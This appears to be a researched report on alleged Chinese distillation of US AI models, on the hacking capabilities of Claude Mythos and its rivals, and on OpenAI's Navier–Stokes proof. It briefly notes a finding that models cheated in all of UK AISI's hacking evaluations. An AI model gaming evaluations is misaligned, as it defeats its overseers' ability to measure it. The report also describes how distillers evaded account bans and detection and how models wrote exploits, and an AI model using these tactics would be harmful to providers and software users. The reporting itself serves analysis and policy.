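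Outsiders can't check these attributions because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it supports US limits on chip exports and cited the campaigns as a further argument for them. Still, its claims are specific, and OpenAI had reported similar behaviour by DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's total is small, but one of its uses for Claude was grading answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, rather than as text to imitate. A grade may be only a few words long, so the text DeepSeek collected could be more valuable than its volume suggests.

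### From the White House memorandum to the September advisory

The US government adopted the accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4, which Asia Times quotes at length. Citing government information, he wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Defense One (2026) reported. He also warned companies against building on "such fragile foundations", in a passage quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

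In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million Claude responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios also defended "legitimate" distillation, which developers use to make smaller and cheaper models.

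The broadest accusation came on 8 September, in joint advisory AA26-251A from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a weaker claim than government direction.

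For most of the companies, the agencies list which models each company copied and what it wanted from them. They say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and StepFun wanted better coding for its Step 4 model. MiniMax allegedly collected reasoning for its M2 model and had its engineers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for their daily work.

The dates in the entry on DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve US models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a month before the oldest Claude model on the list came out. The agencies may mean the later updates to R1 and V3, but the list also includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after mid-2025. It omits o1, the model whose reasoning would have been most useful for DeepSeek to copy in 2024. The advisory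 therefore adds little evidence that DeepSeek used US models to train the original R1.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Buying the data would have changed that figure very little. At the $60 per million tokens OpenAI charged for o1's output, a billion tokens cost $60,000, about 1 percent of the quoted figure. The agencies' argument is stronger if they mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

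Anthropic published new figures within two days, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It now accused seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July alone. It also reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Some contained confidential company data, and the customers believed they were using a Chinese model.

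The accused companies have said almost nothing in public. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters in February, and neither did Alibaba in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander". An embassy spokesman described the advisory as an attack on China's AI development.

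Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, gave a fuller reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He said that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and that the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The second point is true, and Anthropic acknowledges it, but it doesn't address the allegation that the companies used false accounts to distill a competitor's models without permission.

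### How much training text the campaigns could have produced

Multiplying the number of exchanges by the length of a response gives the amount of text collected. Anthropic doesn't report lengths, so suppose that Claude wrote an average of 5,000 tokens each time, somewhat less than the 6,100 that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov measured for R1's chains of thought. The 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure then contain

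16 million × 5,000 = 80 billion tokens

Leading labs don't publish the size of their training runs, but the university team behind K2-Horizon pretrained its largest model on about 17 trillion tokens in all. A frontier run is probably at least as large. The table compares each campaign with that total:

| Company and period | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Share of 17 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, to February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.004% |
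| Moonshot, to February 2026 | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.1% |
| MiniMax, to February 2026 | 13 million | 65 billion | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 61 billion | 0.4% |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 115 billion | 0.7% |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 755 billion | 4.4% |

The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, because a grade takes a few tokens and a long programming task may take tens of thousands. They also assume that the companies kept and used everything, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least part of what it relayed.

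Even so, most of these campaigns were far too small to replace pretraining. They could matter more later in training, when a model needs much less text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the third stage of training R1. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, while the 150,000 that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of it. Alibaba's total may be large enough to matter in pretraining too, since it is about 40 percent of the 1.9 trillion carefully chosen tokens that the K2-Horizon team used to finish pretraining its model.

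### What distillation adds to a follower's speed

The agencies say that distillation makes development "significantly" faster and cheaper, but don't estimate by how much. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. That scale and sophistication is evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, but not of how much worse their models would have been without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole Chinese industry, whose reliance on distillation neither Anthropic nor the agencies have measured.

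Kratsios's concession in April is consistent with the agencies' claim, since a company could rely heavily on distillation and still produce a weaker model than the original. But it limits what that claim can explain, because a Chinese model that equals its supposed teacher must have gained at least some of its ability another way, such as through the company's own reinforcement learning.

Anthropic offers the most direct evidence that the exchanges were useful. It reports that in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Both findings fit the s1 and LIMO experiments, in which examples of reasoning about some problems improved a model's work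 on others. They show that distillation helps a student model, but how far a rival lags also depends on how quickly it could have made the same improvement without distillation.

*Keeping up with the GPTs*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, comes closest to an estimate, with a tentative guess that distillation reduces the computing power needed severalfold. A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers can skip some of the experiments that use up most of a lab's computing power, because those answers are usable training data and its own models can't yet produce anything as good. The lab still needs people who can run the remaining experiments and tell whether the new data has improved its model.

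If distillation speeds up only one stage of building a model, it shortens the whole project by a smaller proportion. Suppose a company needs six months to pretrain a model and six more to teach it to reason and use tools. If distillation makes the second stage three times as fast, that stage takes two months and the project takes eight months instead of twelve. Even if the second stage took no time, pretraining would still take six months. A company that already has a good base model needs only the second stage, so the same speedup cuts its time from six months to two.

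Other shortages can outweigh this help, as happened with DeepSeek's V4 model. Lawfare reports that V4 was released significantly late because DeepSeek tried and failed to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, then had to go back to Nvidia's. More text from Claude would not have solved that problem. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about three to six months behind the best models.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is not among the six companies in the advisory. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distill rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. The founder's choice suggests that the company expected distillation to help. ByteDance's progress might show how fast a company can move without distillation, but we can't measure how much distillation helps by comparing ByteDance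 with the six, because it also differs from them in money, chips and staff.

The benefit of distillation may grow. CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of US models they distill, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. It notes that MiniMax already says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude both to collect examples and to help build software for training models. This ordinary engineering help could speed up a company's research even if none of Claude's answers went into its training data.

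The evidence best supports the conclusion that distillation has saved these companies some time in the later stages of training, particularly in coding and tool use. Nothing the accusers have published contradicts Helen Toner's testimony that other factors matter at least as much. A firmer conclusion would require training the same base model with and without the collected exchanges, and only the accused companies have both the model and the exchanges.

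### Breach of contract or theft

Politicians often call the campaigns theft, but the accusing companies complain mainly of breaches of their terms of service. Mahmood, a policy analyst, told a House committee that Google, Anthropic and xAI had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks that broke those terms. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The terms are a contract, and a customer who breaks them may owe damages or lose the account. It would be difficult to enforce a contract against a company in China that bought access through a chain of resellers.

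For a trade secret claim, the information has to be secret and the rival has to have acquired it by improper means. US federal law counts misrepresentation as improper but explicitly allows reverse engineering. A lab that sells its model's answers to the public will struggle to argue that those answers are secret. It has a stronger case for chains of thought that it takes steps to hide, especially if the rival used a false identity to get them. Copyright helps little, because the US Copyright Office doesn't recognise it in text that a machine wrote without enough human creative input. Anthropic says some resellers used stolen credit cards and login details. That is plainly criminal, but a prosecutor would have to connect the AI company to it.

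Partly for these reasons, US officials have looked to sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such campaigns and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The government could also add the companies to its Entity List, which restricts what US firms may export to listed organisations.

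### Defences and how companies get around them

A lab can look for customers who behave like distillers. In February Anthropic described the signs as a huge volume of requests in a few subjects, very similar prompts, and content that closely matches what a developer would want for training. These signs are harder to spot when a company passes its own customers' questions to Claude, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, because questions written by real people are varied. Resellers also obscure the signs by mixing distillation requests with unrelated traffic.

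Closing the accounts usually delays a campaign only briefly. According to Anthropic, when it banned a group of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second group. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Such overlaps give labs a reason to share information, since one lab's discovery may expose a reseller that serves many companies. US developers do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A critical analysis published by Fudan University, in Shanghai, interprets this cooperation as a sign of American unease about Chinese AI, especially open-weight models.

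Even good detection misses text that is passed on later. Anthropic says some resellers save and sell their customers' conversations with US models. A lab that buys these conversations needs no account, and the original customer may have done nothing wrong.

The agencies also advise US companies to subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the text is less useful for training. The Next Web objects that a company will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who will then get worse answers without knowing it. This would be a serious fault in a product that people use to write software or check medical information.

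Limiting who can use a model at all is more effective. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. It found one case involving its Fable models and many involving the widely available Opus models. A lab that restricts access gives up most of the model's possible customers, and competitors still know that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

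## Claude Mythos and the models that followed it: how long a lead lasts

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at writing code to exploit software flaws. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, mainly through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme.

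Competitors could only read about Mythos, whereas they could use o1-preview from the day it was released. Anthropic has not reported any attempts to distill Mythos. A competitor that matched it quickly must therefore have relied mostly on its own research. This makes the case close to a natural experiment, though an imperfect one, because Glasswing's members could use the model, Anthropic had described some of its methods, and competitors could still train on the outputs of Anthropic's other models.

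### How far ahead Mythos was

An attacker has to discover a flaw and then exploit it. Suppose a program sets aside space for 128 characters but never checks the length of the message it receives. The attacker discovers the flaw by noticing the missing check, then exploits it by writing a message whose extra characters make the computer run the attacker's instructions.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. At the earlier pace, the best model would have reached this level around November. The figure compares Mythos with a trend line, so it doesn't measure how far behind any particular competitor was.

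The evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws is weaker. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. But Glasswing funded a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

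Anthropic's own next improvement was smaller. Mythos 5, released on 9 June, succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, compared with 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

### GPT-5.5, sixteen days later

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. By then the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had tried Mythos on a simulated attack called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

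A week after its release, GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The difference between two and three successes in ten is too small to mean anything.

Sixteen days is too short for a new training run, so OpenAI must have built most of GPT-5.5's hacking ability before Anthropic's announcement. There is no public evidence that OpenAI had inside information. Most likely, two companies with similar resources and methods reached similar abilities at about the same time, and the release dates don't show which was first.

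Mythos soon moved ahead again on these tests. UK AISI received a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 now finished it in three, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Chance could explain this difference too, since two models that each succeed 45 percent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer Mythos also finished a harder simulation, Cooling Tower, three times, which is better evidence of a lead because no other model had finished it.

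Epoch AI traced much of the public argument about Mythos to these two versions. The early one was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the one that Glasswing's members received was much better at exploitation. Many tests were also too easy to separate the models. On UK AISI's six longest short-format tasks, Mythos succeeded every time, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. With newer and harder tests included, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. That puts it roughly four months of progress behind Mythos at the earlier pace, though the uncertainty in both estimates is nearly as large as the difference.

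By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview's lead over publicly released models on this test therefore lasted three and a half months at most. The assessment doesn't name the four models, so some may have been Anthropic's own.

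### Whether small open models had already found the same flaws

Two days after the announcement, sceptics had an apparently strong argument that Mythos was nothing special. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models he tried recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs 11 cents per million tokens.

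The models' results differed on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, Moonshot's Kimi K2 worked out part of it, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rated the code as robust.

These models had much less to do than Mythos. Fort had already picked out the faulty function from a very large body of code and explained where its input came from. A model searching on its own also has to recognise sound code. When a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, that model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times, and three of the others were wrong every time.

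False alarms create a lot of work in a large program. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags half of the sound functions produces about 50,000 reports. At ten minutes per report, checking them all would take a person more than 8,000 hours.

The models also fell short on exploitation. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker send about 304 bytes at a time, but Mythos's attack needed more than 1,000, so Mythos split it across 15 requests. None of the open models suggested this when Fort described the problem to them. Several proposed other solutions, which he did not test. He acknowledged that his experiments don't show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw from start to finish.

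Fort argues more broadly that the system around a model, which chooses what to examine and checks the results, matters more than the model. His company, AISLE, sells such a system and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it also found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026). In a later comparison, AISLE relied on public credits for discovered flaws and conceded that both it and Anthropic might have findings that weren't yet public.

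This record supports Fort on discovery, but it doesn't show what small open models can do, because AISLE used many models, including Anthropic's. Small open models could already recognise some of the flaws once someone pointed them to the right code. They had not reproduced Mythos's ability to write working exploits, where its lead was largest.

### How evaluators turn scores into months

Comparing two models on one benchmark can mislead, so evaluators combine many benchmarks into a single scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

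p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once, so it can estimate a model's ability even if the model attempted only some of the tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

CAISI then converts ability to points, with every 200 points roughly tripling the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Chinese company's leading model in spring 2026, got 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

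3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are 12.5 to 1, so it should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores in a similar way. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. Averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was four months and 8 index points behind the leading closed model.

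Dividing the gap in points by the gap in months gives the leader's implied speed:

8 points / 4 months = 2 points per month

The gap in time and the gap in points don't always change together. If the leader sped up to 4 points per month while the follower stayed 8 points behind, the lag would fall to two months. If the follower stayed four months behind instead, the gap would grow to 16 points, so the difference in what the models can do can grow even when the lag is constant.

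Epoch's method implies progress about twice as fast as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 eight and a half months later, in April 2026, a gain of about 1 point per month. At that pace, a gap of 8 points would equal a lead of about eight months.

One reason for the mismatch is that Epoch AI counts a follower as having caught up even if it is probably still slightly behind. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the follower needs to score higher in only 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the follower's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

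The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. That was above GPT-5, which was 256 days old, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was 153 days old. Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if we count from GPT-5's release, but only five if we count from Gemini 3 Pro's. Epoch's method resembles the five-month count, because it uses the date when the leader moved ahead of the follower's level.

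### Why estimates for DeepSeek V4 range from two months to eight

DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind, because V4 performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek's published benchmark results implied a smaller gap than either estimate, because they put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

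Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's results include these:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (public mathematics contest) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking, from an existing set of challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
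| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private programming tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

V4 was close to Opus 4.6 on the public science, mathematics and programming tests but far behind it on the private and semi-private ones. A model can do well on a public test without showing the same skill elsewhere, because the questions may have entered its training data or its developer may have trained it on similar ones.

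Choosing the version of a model that scores best has a similar effect. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 3.7 points above their true level on average. A private test removes this advantage because the company can't use it to choose a version.

Tuning to public tests is probably not the whole explanation. V4 also did badly on a hacking test that CAISI built from challenges on an existing platform, though CAISI estimated the score from only part of that test. V4 may be weaker at hacking and unfamiliar kinds of reasoning than at exam questions.

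An outside evaluator can make a model look worse by running it badly. CAISI guarded against this by using DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproducing the company's GPQA result. It also committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did worst. These precautions make its estimate more credible than a comparison based on results DeepSeek selected. The eight-month figure still depends, however, on counting from GPT-5's release.

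UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 matched a five-month-old model on short hacking tasks. On The Last Ones, a different kind of hacking test, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new.

Epoch AI's four-month figure averages the gap for whichever open model led on each day, under a lenient rule, so it is not an estimate for V4. Epoch warns that it may understate the true gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's figure is a better guide to V4's general ability, while Epoch's is more useful for tracking the leading open models over time, as long as the method stays the same.

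### When open-weight models approached Mythos

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

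However, GLM-5.2 was catching up with models from before Mythos. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks and Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on The Last Ones. UK AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

Kimi K3 partly repeated Mythos's result. Moonshot released the model on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which no model had done before April. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models.

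K3 was much further behind at exploitation. The evaluators used ExploitBench, which tests a model on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. The best US models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 on none. K3 scored 32 percent overall, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, by reaching earlier stages of an attack. Whether an open model had matched Mythos within 100 days therefore depends on whether the standard is finishing a simulated attack once or writing the most dangerous exploits.

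On 14 August Z.ai said its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Barry reported that GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch's hacking index and matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That puts it at the level of January or February, before Mythos, if we count back from the August announcement, or March or April if we count from October. The six-to-seven-month figure alone therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level.

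GLM-5.3 could write useful exploits. The Firefox browser's developers publish fixes to its code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to learn what was wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 did not have to discover the flaws itself, because the fixes showed where they were.

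Distillation may have helped the Chinese companies, but probably not distillation from Mythos. They could have trained on the outputs of other US models and on public accounts of hacking. Anthropic's announcement could also have shown them that the skill was worth pursuing.

Price also complicates the comparison between open and closed models. UK AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. Someone with $85 could run V4 about 71 times. The extra attempts would help if V4 sometimes got through the difficult steps by luck, but not if it always stopped at the same step.

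The success counts also warrant some caution because UK AISI reported in July that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations.

### The lag at the end of 2026

In October 2025, Epoch AI first used its general index to estimate the lag, and found an average of three months since January 2023 and a gap of about 7 points. Both figures rose only slightly in 2026, to four months and 8 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a gap of only 5 points on the same index on 1 September. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, campaigns for open software, but it took this figure from Epoch's data.

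Mozilla also compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete, measured by how long a person would need. It used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models mostly on software tasks, and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind. The length of task that the best closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so the ratio between the leader's tasks and the follower's was

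2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When open models could handle a one-hour task, closed models could handle one of about an hour and three quarters.

The table collects the main estimates for open-weight models:

| Published | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 in five fields | 8 months |
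| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 at hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

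Raschka's lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is compatible with the 93 days in the table if the 64 days run to the model's release and the 93 days run to 3 December. After a model is released, its lag grows by a day each day until a better open model replaces it. Raschka put Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind on the same date.

In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and forecast in June that the lag would reach zero on that date, 3 December 2026. He doubted the result because when he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. Raschka's estimate for that day confirms his doubts.

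Long-term trends are hard to measure partly because benchmarks become outdated. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark belongs to a particular period, so models from every period shouldn't be judged by one fixed set. Once the leaders score near the maximum on an old test, followers can close the gap on it even if the leaders are still pulling ahead on harder work. Cloutier and colleagues still think the progress in summer 2026 was real. They believe GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that customers were paying Anthropic for, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work.

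### Models that labs keep to themselves

All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test or whose results a company has published. As with o1, Anthropic's real lead began before the public one, since UK AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview before 7 April. The lag between the dates when two labs had equally good models is

public lag + time the leader waited − time the follower waited

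Suppose an open model is released four months after the closed model it matches. If the leader had waited three months before release and the follower had waited two weeks, the true lag was six and a half months. If both had waited equally long, the four-month figure would be accurate. Companies rarely disclose these waiting times, so outsiders can't correct the published figures.

Restricted releases also make the lag harder to measure. In June 2026 the US government shut down access to Mythos 5, then let Anthropic offer it again to a limited group of approved organisations. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, Axios reported. Evaluators may have too few results to include such models in a general index. If the leaders restrict their best models while followers continue to publish theirs, the measured lag can shrink even as the real lag grows.

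## The Navier–Stokes proof: what rivals gain from a rumour of success

Anthropic's competitors could read about Mythos, but in September 2026 OpenAI had much less to go on. It heard an exaggerated rumour that someone had solved two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It set an unreleased model to work on all the remaining ones and within a week had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In fact, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved an easier, related problem, partly with OpenAI's own products.

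### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any external force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were still open.

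Clay accepts a proof of any of four statements. A and B are that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D are that some smooth outside force makes a flow blow up. OpenAI proved C and D. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the case without a force, which this proof doesn't settle.

Allowing a force makes the problem easier to approach. A mathematician can choose any flow and define f as whatever force the equation then requires. The hard part, according to OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is to find a flow that blows up while this force stays smooth. OpenAI used a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up. With τ for the time left before the blowup, and h for a fixed number below 1/100, the highest speeds in its core grow like τ^(−1/2−h) while its volume shrinks like τ^(3/2−h). The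 core's energy is proportional to speed squared times volume:

(τ^(−1/2−h))² × τ^(3/2−h) = τ^(1/2−3h)

As τ approaches zero, the speed grows without limit while the core's energy falls to zero. But joining the vortex to the calmer fluid around it would take an infinite force. OpenAI's proof adds a series of small pulses at the join, and their motion supplies the missing force.

OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check covers only the statement as written in Lean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, objected that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. Such a mismatch is a problem for anyone relying on Lean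 to verify the written argument, but a Lean proof of the right statement establishes the theorem whichever argument it follows.

Mathematicians have also worked through the written argument. Lei and Ren (2026), both at Fudan University, rewrote the first half more readably in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* and called OpenAI's work "a major advance". They followed it in November with a self-contained paper, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. The theorem is proved, but *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Clay's rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers an award. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

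### From the rumour to the announcement

OpenAI gave its account in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Buckmaster had published his own the night before. Together they give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity |
| 22 August | They finished checking the proof in Lean |
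| 28 August | OpenAI began training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI heard the rumour and started on all six open Millennium problems |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents completed the Navier–Stokes proof, after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | OpenAI finished its Lean check and told Buckmaster about the proof |
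| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge published their results, just before midnight |
| 8 September | OpenAI published its proof |

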